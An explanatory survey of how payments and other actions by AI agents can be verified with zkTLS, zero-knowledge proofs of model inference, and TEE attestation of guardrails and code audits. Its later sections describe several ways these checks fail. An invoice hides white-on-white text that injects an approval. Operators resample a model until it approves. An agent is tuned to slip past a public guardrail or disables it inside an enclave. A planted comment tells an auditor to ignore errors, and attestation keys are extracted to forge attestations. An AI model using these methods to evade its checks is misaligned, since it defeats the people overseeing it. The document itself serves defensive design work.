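Most websites don't sign the data they send. They use the TLS protocol, in which the server proves its identity with a certificate and agrees on secret keys with the user's computer. Both sides use the same keys to encrypt and authenticate data, so the user's computer can produce a correctly authenticated message that the server never sent. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares the record of a session that a user ran alone to a screenshot, which anyone could have edited.

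The zkTLS technique adds a witness to the session while it is running. In one version, the user's computer and the witness jointly run the user's side of the connection. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes this for AI agents: neither party can complete the session without the other, only the agent's side can read the text, and the witness signs a commitment to the record. In the other version, the encrypted traffic passes through the witness. Afterwards, the agent can reveal one field or prove a statement about it, for example that a balance is above $10,000.

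The joint version needs a lot of data. TLSNotary estimated that its planned 2025 upgrade would require about 39 megabytes of uploads for a one-kilobyte request and a 100-kilobyte reply.

Only the witness can be fully convinced by such a proof, because the witness and the user could have invented the session together. A gate on a company's own server can act as the witness, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone else. A smart contract cannot take part in a TLS session, so it has to rely on the signature of an outside witness, called a notary. To reduce this dependence, TLSNotary suggests requiring several independent notaries to agree, or using notaries that lose a bond if they cheat.

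*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) uses zkTLS in a system that ties an agent to its owner and its program code. The system produces a chain of proofs that the owner's face matches a stored template, that the agent's configuration matches a hash on a blockchain, and that the agent's program processed its inputs correctly in each turn of a conversation. These inputs often come from outside sources, such as a language model on another company's server. A proof that the program correctly processed a forged reply would still be valid, so each turn also includes a proof about the TLS session. This proof covers checking the server's certificate, deriving the keys, decrypting the reply and verifying its authentication code.

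The design, as Lin and colleagues describe it, has no witness and needs one. The agent's own machine records the session and holds the keys, and their threat model allows an attacker to control that machine. Such an attacker can open a genuine connection to the bank's server, write a false reply, encrypt it with the session key and compute a correct authentication code. Every check inside the proof then passes. Lin and colleagues claim that a forger would have to break TLS, but this is wrong because, as TLSNotary explains, TLS gives both sides the keys they would need to forge messages.

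It is also much slower than the limit check. On an Apple M1 computer, Lin and colleagues needed 15 seconds to generate the face proof, 31 seconds for the configuration proof and 38 to 40 seconds for the proof of each turn. Verification always took less than a tenth of a second. They don't give a separate figure for zkTLS. Forty seconds per turn would be too slow for an ordinary conversation but acceptable before a $10,000 payment.

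Some agents contact websites through a routing service that builds their requests. *TrustedARI* (2026) points out that existing joint-session designs suit this arrangement poorly because they let the routing service read the request, cannot assemble a request from several hidden fields, or require proofs about an impractically large part of the session.

Even with an honest witness, zkTLS proves only which server sent the data, not that the data are true, so a prompt injection on a real website can still have a valid proof of origin.

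### Turning an intention into a rule

Before a gate can check anything, somebody has to translate what the operator wants into a condition on recorded data. This works well for the rule "no order for this client may exceed $10 million". Its encoded form is

*amount in cents* ≤ 1,000,000,000

and every correct program will give the same answer for the same order.

Even this rule requires some decisions. As written, it blocks one order for $12.5 million but allows two for $6.25 million each, so the author may want a daily total. The author also has to choose an exchange rate for foreign shares and decide whether accounts held by members of one family count together. If a database supplies dollars where the rule expects cents, a $500 million order is read as $5 million and passes. Somebody can write down and test solutions to all of these problems.

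Another possible rule is "place no order that would harm the client". Suppose a retired client will need her savings next year, and the agent wants to put $50,000 of them into a fund that allows no withdrawals for five years. The order is far below the limit but would probably harm her. Another client wants to sell $11 million of shares to finish buying a business. That order is over the limit, but he could lose the deal if it is blocked.

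The author could add conditions on age, risk class or withdrawal dates. A ban on long-term funds for retired clients would stop the $50,000 order, but it would also stop a retired client investing for her grandchildren. The database may not record what either client is planning. Whether an order causes harm also depends on future prices and on what the client values. Two careful advisers may disagree, and there is no agreed formula for the proof to use.

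Gopalakrishna gives the similar example of whether a message is appropriate for a client, and concludes that such criteria don't reduce cleanly to arithmetic. A language model could make the judgement, and the gateway could log the model's input and output. Proofs of model inference, the subject of the next section, could also show that a particular model produced the answer, but not that the answer was right.

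Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note that even a rule that can be encoded may differ from what its author meant. o1Labs recommends that a person approve the compiled rule the gate will enforce, rather than a plain-language summary, because the translation may contain a mistake. This helps only if that person can read the compiled rule, and even a careful reader may not think of the two orders for $6.25 million.

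Gopalakrishna leaves open whether a failed proof should lead to refusal or human review. For the $11 million sale, review is better. The limit has usefully stopped an unusual order, and an employee can call the client to check it.

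## Proof that a particular model made the decision

When a rule can't be written as arithmetic, an operator can let a machine-learning model judge each case. The gate then requires evidence that the agreed model made the judgement, rather than a cheaper model, an altered one or an employee approving the action by hand. Researchers call such proofs zkML (zero-knowledge machine learning).

### The NovaNet demonstration

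Arc (2025) describes a demonstration in which two agents with their own wallets pay each other in USDC on a blockchain called Arc. A compliance model reads data about both sides and decides whether they pass a policy. A service called NovaNet proves that the model evaluated the data correctly, and then the payment goes out. The blockchain records a link between the transfer and a hash of the proof. ICME Labs makes NovaNet and has published the prover's code as *jolt atlas*.

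The proof exists before the money moves, but the payment depends on a valid proof only if something verifies it first. A contract cannot do that from the proof's hash, so in the sequence that Arc describes, the software around the agents' wallets would have to verify it. An outsider has to trust whoever runs that software, because a payment made with an invalid proof, or with the hash of random data, would leave a record that looked the same as one for a valid proof. The hash still helps an auditor, who can later ask for the full proof, confirm that it matches the hash and verify it.

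*Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes a contract that holds the fee for a model call and releases it only in a transaction that also verifies a proof that a specific circuit ran. The contract runs on a test network and protects the buyer of the model's answer rather than the owner of any money the answer is about. A similar contract could hold a $10,000 payment that a model has to approve, but it would also have to check that the proven output was "approve" and that the proven input described this payment.

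### How a run of a model is proved

A neural network mostly alternates between multiplying numbers by large grids of weights, which are values set during training, and passing the results through non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. The prover has to show that it did all of this correctly and with the agreed weights.

Proving that a particular model made a decision starts with a commitment to the model's weights. In the system presented in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the prover hashes the weights in pieces, then hashes the hashes together until one short value remains. Anyone who downloads an open model can recompute that value, and the same value works for any number of proofs.

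The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, so numbers wrap around, as in the limit check on the $7.35 million order. Sable's numbers wrap around at the prime 2,130,706,433. Because this prime is small, each number fits in one machine word, which makes the prover fast. But a dishonest prover could exploit the wrap, for example by reporting a sum of 2,130,706,438 as 5. Solberg therefore attaches bounds to every intermediate result. In one test on a small model, a forged value that relies on wrapping changes every token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. The verifier rejects the forgery but would accept it if one of the bounds were looser.

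To check a matrix product, the verifier does not have to repeat it. Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Once the prover has fixed *C*, the verifier draws random multipliers, say 2 and 3 for the rows and 1 and 4 for the columns. Adding up the rows of *A* with their multipliers gives (11, 16). Adding up the columns of *B* with theirs gives (29, 39). If the claim is true, *C* combined both ways must equal

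11 · 29 + 16 · 39 = 943

and it does. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, *C* would have given 955. When the multipliers come from a very large set, a wrong *C* has a negligible chance of passing.

In a real model the sum on the left has thousands of terms, and the verifier doesn't have the numbers in it. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check the sum without them. Sable uses it, and so does the prover described in *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026). In each round the prover answers a fresh random challenge that halves the number of terms, so 4,096 terms take 12 rounds. This leaves one claim about the weights and one about the layer's inputs. The prover settles the first by opening the commitment. The layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the prover repeats the process on that layer to prove the second claim, and so on back to the prompt.

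Non-linear functions need another method, because expressing them through additions and multiplications takes a great many steps. Benno and colleagues use tables instead. A table lists every permitted input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is a row of the table. One way to show this, which Sable uses, packs each pair into a single number and compares two sums of fractions. If the prover looked up row 2 twice and row 5 once, then

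1/(*X* − 2) + 1/(*X* − 2) + 1/(*X* − 5) = 2/(*X* − 2) + 1/(*X* − 5)

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table row, with the number of times that row is used as the numerator. The verifier tests the equation at a random *X*. A value that isn't in the table, say 7, would add 1/(*X* − 7) to the left side, and no row on the right could match it.

This test can miss a made-up entry in a finite field. If the prover used the entry exactly 2,130,706,433 times, its fractions would add up to zero. One run of a 32-billion-parameter model over 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into groups of at most about a billion, each with its own count.

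At the end, the verifier checks the prover's answers from every round and the openings of the commitment. It also checks that the prompt and reply are the ones in question. The verifier never runs the model and doesn't need the weights.

The lookups can take longer to prove than the multiplications, even though multiplications make up most of the computation when a model runs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured proving times for models with between one and two billion parameters on 512 tokens. Softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time, while all the matrix multiplications with weights took four to six seconds.

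None of these steps hides anything by itself. Jolt Atlas hides the run by sending commitments in place of values and by mixing the real run with a random one. Sable omits this protection. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

### Why the proven model is not quite the served model

Models normally compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so results depend on the order of additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order can change with the software and with how many requests a server processes together. When two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and every later token depends on that choice.

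A proof needs a single right answer, so these systems use fixed-point arithmetic. They multiply each number by a power of two and round the result to a whole number. With a factor of 256, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 187, which stands for 0.7305. The product of two such numbers is 256 times too large, so the prover also has to show that it scaled the product back down and rounded it correctly.

The rounding changes the model's predictions. Solberg compared the integer and usual 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on Wikipedia text. Their first choice of next token agreed at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher, compared with 0.7% higher for a common 8-bit floating-point format. Scores on standard tests were less affected. On two newer models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals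 on a test of general knowledge and 1.7 points on school mathematics.

Small differences add up over a whole reply. FlashProve, a prover that Anthropic released in November 2026, uses an integer version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared this version with 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software, no reply matched the integer model's top choice at every token. An honest provider serving the ordinary model would therefore have failed a strict check on every reply.

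The provider can avoid this by serving the integer version from the start. Solberg's software for doing so produced 27.5 tokens per second for a single user, slightly more than the 8-bit floating-point version, and ran at 79% of that version's speed with 32 simultaneous requests. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, instead leaves ordinary serving unchanged, including its random choices. So far this takes a lot of computation. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

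A difference between the integer version and the original model could change whether a gate approves a payment, since "approve" and "refuse" may be one token apart. Whoever selects the model has to test the integer version, because the proofs cover that version.

### What the proofs cost

The computation needed for these proofs has fallen very quickly. Benno and colleagues estimate that general-purpose provers need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. In January 2025, *TopLoc* estimated that a single 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 to check. The best-known system at that time, zkLLM (2024), could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under fifteen minutes.

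The zkLLM figures in the table come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured zkLLM on a smaller model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's time for VerInf. Most of the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg gives the times for Sable and for zkGPT, whose design Qu, Sun and colleagues present in *zkGPT*. A dash marks a missing figure.

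| System | Model and parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | – | – | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | – | CPU | about 22 s | – | – |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, 125 million | 16 | 32 CPU threads | 104 s | – | – |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 | – | 14.3 hours | – | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 per request | One H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | about 220 s for 24 requests | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s |
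| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |

The rows are not directly comparable. zkGPT and DeepProve ran on ordinary processors, and Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Dividing DeepProve's time by 16 would also not give a reliable time per token, because *Bits Under ZK-LLM* found that going from 4 to 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long. In a like-for-like comparison, Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

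Benno and colleagues benchmark Jolt Atlas on two small models, GPT-2 and a language model with about 250,000 parameters, and want it to run on ordinary devices. Attestable, a start-up, claims a much higher speed of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels these benchmarks as alpha results. According to Infobae, the company has not published its code, so nobody outside it can check the claim yet.

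Solberg notes that FlashProve reaches its headline speed of about 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests. The 220 seconds in the table are the time for such a batch, with 1,024 tokens per request (24 × 1,024 tokens, divided by 111 per second). If all the proofs in a batch finish together, a payment that depends on one of them waits nearly four minutes, not the nine seconds that the headline speed suggests for a single request. Batching is therefore more useful to a provider who proves replies after sending them than to a gate, which has to wait for the result.

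Proving also still takes much more time than the computation itself. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software, according to Help Net Security, and proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

A gate that accepts weaker assurance can use evidence that takes much less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to every intermediate value of a run and then reveals the values along a path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12. But a path covers only a small part of the computation, so a single altered value elsewhere could go undetected. A later section covers systems that re-run the model when somebody disputes its answer.

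### Proving a 2,000-token decision before the payment

Sable proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 tokens per second. At that rate, a 2,000-token decision would take about 45 seconds to prove.

The proof has to cover the prompt as well. If the model reads 2,096 tokens of instructions and invoice and writes 2,000 tokens, the total is 4,096, the length Solberg measured, and generating the proof takes 92.5 seconds. Writing the reply takes about 73 seconds at Sable's single-user speed, and checking the proof takes 19 seconds, so the payment goes out after about three minutes instead of a little over one. For a $10,000 transfer to a supplier, that delay is reasonable, and the proof's cost of 6.4 cents at public GPU prices is trivial.

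Sable's results show that a decision by an open language model with 32 billion parameters can be proved before an action when the model processes a few thousand tokens. Until recently, it was reasonable to think that this was possible only for small classifiers. A classifier, such as one that sorts payments into "allow" and "refuse", is easier to prove because it reads a fixed set of inputs once and gives one answer, whereas a language model goes through all its layers for every token.

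Small models still have an advantage when a smart contract has to check the proof before allowing an action. A bank's server can download a 135 MiB proof and spend 19 seconds checking it, but that is far too much for a contract. Benno and colleagues chose Jolt Atlas's commitment method partly because contracts can check it easily. Solberg plans to replace Sable's proofs with smaller proofs that the verifier accepted the originals, but has built only parts of this.

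Proof systems still cannot cover most of a frontier model's reasoning. An agent at work may read long documents and write many thousands of tokens before it proposes a payment. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens. Sable has gone up to 16,384, which took 398 seconds and used 72 of the GPU's 96 GiB of memory. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so four times as many tokens require about sixteen times as many comparisons. Even at the same number of tokens per second, 100,000 tokens would take about 40 minutes and would not fit in that GPU's memory.

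The companies that sell the strongest models keep their weights secret, which rules out Sable in its present form. FlashProve hides the weights, but Infobae reports that it reveals the model's architecture and that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. It is also a research prototype, and Ticong found no announced plan to build it into Anthropic's commercial services. An operator who rents a closed model cannot produce such proofs without the provider's help.

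A practical design for now is to let the large model propose the payment and a smaller model decide whether to approve it. The operator can prove the smaller model's run, but that proof does not cover how the large model came to its proposal.

### Which part of the decision the proof covers

By default, FlashProve proves only one token, for example that the committed model's top choice after a given text is "approve". Whether this is enough for a payment decision depends on who wrote the text. If the model wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, a dishonest operator could replace that reasoning with text that leads to "approve" and still get a valid proof of the last token. An optional setting checks every token of the reply, but against a looser standard than the model's top choice. A Sable proof covers every token the model generated and the point where it stopped, so an operator cannot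 cut off a reply before it reaches an objection.

An operator can also exploit random sampling. Language models often pick among likely tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. If a model approves a suspicious invoice in 5% of runs, an operator who repeats the run 60 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one approval, and the proof of that run will be valid. Sable derives its random choices from a number that the client supplies, so the server cannot choose them. For a payment, the gate should supply this number and accept only one run per invoice. It should also fix the prompt, or the operator could reword the request until the model approved the invoice.

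Software errors could also let a false proof through. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol is sound. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that provably accepts only the statements the theorem covers. The fast verifier for everyday use has no such guarantee, though Help Net Security reports that the two agreed on every test proof. The team doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all describe the same system.

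### A correct run can still approve a bad payment

Allen and colleagues divide an automated decision into the user's intent, the program, its input and its output. An inference proof shows that the program produced that output from that input, but not that the program does what the user intended.

Suppose the $10,000 invoice contains a sentence, in white text on a white background, saying that the finance director has already approved it. The model reads the sentence and answers "approve". The proof the gate receives is valid, because the right model ran correctly on the full invoice. Even a prover a thousand times faster would not prevent this attack, because the hidden sentence misleads the model without interfering with the computation.

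A valid proof also doesn't rule out ordinary mistakes. Benno and colleagues cite companion work on proven guardrails for agents with an accuracy of over 99%. At exactly 99%, a gate that handles 10,000 payments would make about 100 wrong decisions, each with a valid proof. Attackers can make mistakes more likely. When the weights are public, as they are for the models Sable suits, an attacker can test thousands of invoices on their own computer and submit only one that the model approves.

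The proof lets the company rely on earlier tests of the model. If an independent evaluator has tested the committed version on forged invoices, the company knows that this version, and no cheaper substitute, judged its payment. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic names for FlashProve is letting evaluators confirm that the public gets the model they tested. How much this helps depends on the tests, since a model that accepted every forged invoice could also supply valid proofs, and no tests cover every sentence an attacker might hide in an invoice. So it makes sense to keep simple rules alongside the model, such as a list of approved suppliers or a daily spending cap, which still apply if somebody has manipulated the model into approving a payment.

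## Hardware attestation that a safety check ran

A developer may claim that its agent passes every reply through a safety filter, but a remote user cannot see whether it does. zkML could prove that the filter's model ran, but even fast systems add minutes to a decision. A TEE runs ordinary software at close to its usual speed and can attest to which software it ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE for guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's inputs, tool calls and replies and block those that break a rule.

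### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

The user wants to know that the guardrail ran, but the developer wants to keep the agent, especially its instructions, secret. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the software into a public part and a private part.

1. The developer loads a public program, the wrapper, into the TEE. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings. The TEE hashes the wrapper as it loads, and this hash is the measurement, *m*.
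2. The wrapper loads the private agent. The TEE has already taken the measurement, so *m* reveals nothing about the agent.
3. A user sends a message *x*. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to what goes in and out, and obtains a response *r*.
4. The wrapper computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*). The TEE signs *m* and *d* together, which produces the attestation.
5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the expected value, and hashes the message and response to check *d*.

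The TEE will sign any *d* a program gives it. The user can rely on *d* only because *m* identifies the wrapper, whose public code computes *d* after the guardrail has run. The developer can't delete the guardrail call without changing *m*, or edit the response after the wrapper computes *d* without causing a mismatch with *d*.

The user needs to know the expected *m* in advance. They can build the wrapper from source and hash the result, or rely on someone who has done so. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies TEEs to services that route requests to language models, stresses that a measurement indicates good code only if it can be traced to audited, reproducibly built source. The user also needs the public key of the company behind the TEE and some reason to think the guardrail is good.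 Jin and colleagues expect most users to rely on a community of researchers and testers to judge the guardrail.

### The prototype

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram. The agent used the language model GPT-5.1 and ran in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's service for isolating programs in its cloud. Inside the enclave, the agent could reach the model only through the wrapper, so the wrapper could check every prompt, tool call and reply.

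The two guardrails tested were Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which extracts the factual claims from a reply and searches the web for evidence about them.

| Step | With the TEE | Without it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing the reply in that test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
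| Writing the reply in that test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |
| Creating the attestation | 0.10 s | – | – |
| Verifying the attestation | 0.005 s | – | – |

The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, although these four comparisons average 30%. Individual times varied widely. Encryption and the extra network steps cause most of the delay, which is small for a chatbot and negligible for a $10,000 payment.

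The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw, mainly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in the enclave's memory. The total is still only about $140 a month.

To test the checks, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. This confirms that the software correctly compares hashes and signatures, which are designed to catch such changes. But the tests did not include an agent trying to get around the guardrail from inside the enclave.

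The attestation also covers only part of the guardrail. Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, a commercial service. A valid attestation therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and applied the answer. If OpenRouter had substituted a worse model, *m* and *d* would still have passed. Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust such services.

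Running the guardrail's model in a TEE as well would remove this dependence. Allen and colleagues report that running an 8-billion-parameter language model, the size of Llama Guard 3, in a TEE on Nvidia's processors slows it by less than 7%.

In the Telegram version, the agent decides when to request an attestation, and the hash leaves out the user's message. A user could therefore receive a genuine attestation for an answer to somebody else's question. The agent also writes the text for attestation separately from the reply the user sees. In the paper's example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The visible reply begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", but the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". As printed, the two would have different hashes, so a careful user would have to reject the attestation even though the advice is the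 same. The wrapper would solve both problems if it hashed every message and reply automatically.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. At that detection rate, 46 out of 100 unsafe replies would reach users with a valid attestation. Loki caught 81% of false statements but flagged 39% of true ones.

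Because the guardrail has to be public so that users can compute *m*, a dishonest developer can test it privately for as long as they like, find wording that it accepts, and instruct the agent to use that wording. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting valid proofs. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the general point that a TEE cannot establish whether the intent behind its code was legitimate.

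The private agent might also disable the guardrail. If it can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it could request a signature on text that the guardrail never checked, and *m* would stay the same because the TEE measured the wrapper earlier. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only instructions for the model, not executable code. The public part must then have no tool that runs arbitrary commands, since a developer could instruct the agent to use it.

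### Attesting before a tool call

Proof-of-Guardrail's wrapper can already block a tool call inside the enclave. But the attestation goes to the user with the reply, so a bank that receives a payment request has no evidence that any check ran. The system would need several changes to serve as a gate for a $10,000 payment.

The bank has to become the verifier and refuse any payment without a valid attestation. To prevent replay, it also has to send a nonce with each request, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes. The hash would then cover the payment instead of a conversation:

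*d* = H(nonce, payer, payee, amount, invoice, verdict)

The attestation must include the verdict because a guardrail can run correctly and refuse the payment. The bank recomputes *d* from the transfer it is about to make, which ties the attestation to that transfer, as the Proof Gateway ties its proofs to one order. The wrapper must request an attestation for every payment rather than let the agent decide when to, and the agent must have no other access to the account.

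At the prototype's speeds, the Llama Guard check, the attestation and the verification would together take about 0.65 seconds. Llama Guard would be poorly suited to checking invoices, but a program that checked them against a supplier list and a spending cap could run in the same place and would probably be faster.

The bank could also check the TEE once, at the start. NVIDIA describes doing this on its own hardware, where a program must pass attestation before it receives any secrets. For payments, the wrapper could generate a key pair inside the TEE and include the public key in its attestation. The bank would register that key and then accept only payments signed with the matching private key, which never leaves the TEE. This saves a tenth of a second per payment, but the bank has to cancel the key if anyone finds a flaw in the processor or the wrapper.

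Neither method detects changes made to the program after it loads. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes that the basic measurements cover only a TEE's initial state. Some systems therefore also keep a protected log of the files the program opens later.

### When the program is secret

Many operators would not want to publish the program that approves their payments, because its fraud rules may be valuable and criminals could study them. But without the code, the bank cannot work out what *m* should be. If the operator supplies *m*, the attestation confirms only that a program with that hash is running. The program could check invoices carefully or approve everything from one supplier.

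Allen and colleagues consider whether a zero-knowledge proof about the code could help, but object that it isn't tied to the running copy of the program and that properties such as "contains no backdoor" are hard to express in a form that can be proved. Including the code's hash in the proof would solve the first problem, because the bank could compare the hash with the attestation. The second problem is much harder to solve, for the same reason that "place no order that would harm the client" was hard to encode.

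In one proposal, a language model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) reads the secret code and assesses it for problems such as known vulnerabilities, unsafe software components or backdoors. The TEE then signs the assessment together with the code's hash. The bank receives the hash and the assessment but never sees the code.

There is still a gap between the source code that an auditor reads and the program that a computer runs. Imamura closes it with two certificates, both issued by TEEs running public software:

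1. A build program turns the secret source code into a runnable program. Its certificate links the hash of the source, *h*, to the measurement of the finished program, *m*.
2. An audit program examines the source code. Its certificate links *h* to a verdict and lists the settings of the audit.
3. The running program attests to its own measurement. The bank checks that this equals *m* and that both certificates contain the same *h* and the same build settings.

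If the developer has a clean version audited and then runs a different one, one of these comparisons fails. One audit can cover any number of copies of the program. It may not cover shared libraries that the program loads from the host machine, since these can change while *m* stays the same.

Imamura has built a small part of this. The prototype runs Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for common security mistakes, inside a TEE and produces the audit certificate. It does not include the build certificate or a language model.

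Rowstron (2026) tested a language model as the auditor in *Agentic Witnessing*. An outsider asks questions about a private codebase, and the auditor may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so an outsider limited to 40 questions learns at most 80 bits, too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key.

The test used the code of 21 published computer science papers, with questions such as whether the code implements the system the paper describes. Rowstron reports that the auditor could tell a paper's own code from another paper's. That is encouraging, but spotting such a mismatch is far easier than finding a backdoor that a skilled programmer has tried to hide.

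The auditor in this prototype also sent parts of the code outside the TEE to a model such as GPT or Gemini, using an access key supplied by the party under audit. A small open model could run entirely inside the TEE, but Rowstron thinks the stronger outside models are often necessary for now.

### How reliable such an audit is

Allen and colleagues say it is an open research question how well language models judge whether an agent is trustworthy, and how to make the audits robust against code written to pass them while hiding a backdoor.

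A developer can attack the audit by putting instructions for the auditor in the code, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the auditor cannot avoid reading these, because it has to read the files. The system records everything the auditor reads in a chain of hashes, so the developer cannot later deny having planted the comment. This may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it doesn't help a bank that has already released $10,000 because of the verdict. The detailed record also stays with the audited company unless somebody compels the company to produce it.

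A developer can also run the auditor privately and rewrite the backdoor until it passes, as with a public guardrail. This is possible because Imamura requires the audit program and its settings, including any prompts for a language model, to be public. If they were secret, the bank would only be trusting a different secret program.

Imamura points out that a developer may also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, and advises anyone relying on the audits to specify which one they require. That stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but not from repeating the required audit until the result is favourable. Allowing only one audit per hash would achieve little, because adding a single space to the source code produces a new hash.

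These audits are more convincing as a check on careless developers than on dishonest ones. A developer who has overlooked an outdated software library has no reason to hide it, so the auditor only has to recognise it. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how often the auditor would succeed against a developer who is trying to deceive it.

Fixed tests give results that are easier to interpret than a model's opinion. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks on a secret model inside a TEE and publishing the scores with a hash of the model. Users later receive attestations that they are talking to the same model. A bank could use this to require a minimum score on a test of resistance to prompt injection, although the score would provide little evidence of resistance to attacks that the test left out.

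### Attacks on the hardware since 2025

All these designs depend on the attestation key staying secret. In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that broke this assumption on widely used server processors. WireTap and Battering RAM affected machines with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the problem to current Intel and AMD systems. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected products.

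The TEE.fail researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for a program that never ran. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermines Nvidia's processor attestation, which relies on the Intel and AMD systems.

All three attacks require physical access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost of the equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail at about $1,000. It also describes how the researchers used the keys. The WireTap team forged an attestation to join a blockchain's test network and received the secret from which the network derives its own keys. The TEE.fail team forged an attestation with a meaningless measurement, and Intel's verification software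 gave it the highest level of trust.

The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended an additional memory protection, available on newer processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. It also told people who rely on attestations to find out how well the machines are physically protected. AMD planned no mitigations for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

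These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised. Allen and colleagues explain that server TEEs were made less resistant to physical attack so that they could protect much more memory with little loss of speed. They add that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer from helping a spy agency issue valid attestations for a fake TEE.

Some attacks work without physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reports on one called Fabricked, from a USENIX Security 2026 paper, that lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge AMD attestations. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with an update, but the Ritual engineer expects the weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail to last as long as the affected hardware.

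### An operator who owns the machine

Suppose the company that runs a purchasing agent keeps the agent and its guardrail on its own server and sends attestations to the bank. The company can physically access that server at any time, unobserved. If it extracts the attestation key, it can sign a statement that the public guardrail approved any payment it chooses. The signature is valid, *m* has the expected value and *d* matches the payment, so all the checks in Proof-of-Guardrail pass.

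A bank that doubts the company's honesty should therefore treat such an attestation as little better than the company's own signature. The attestation is more useful against a manipulated agent or a remote intruder, because neither can physically open the server.

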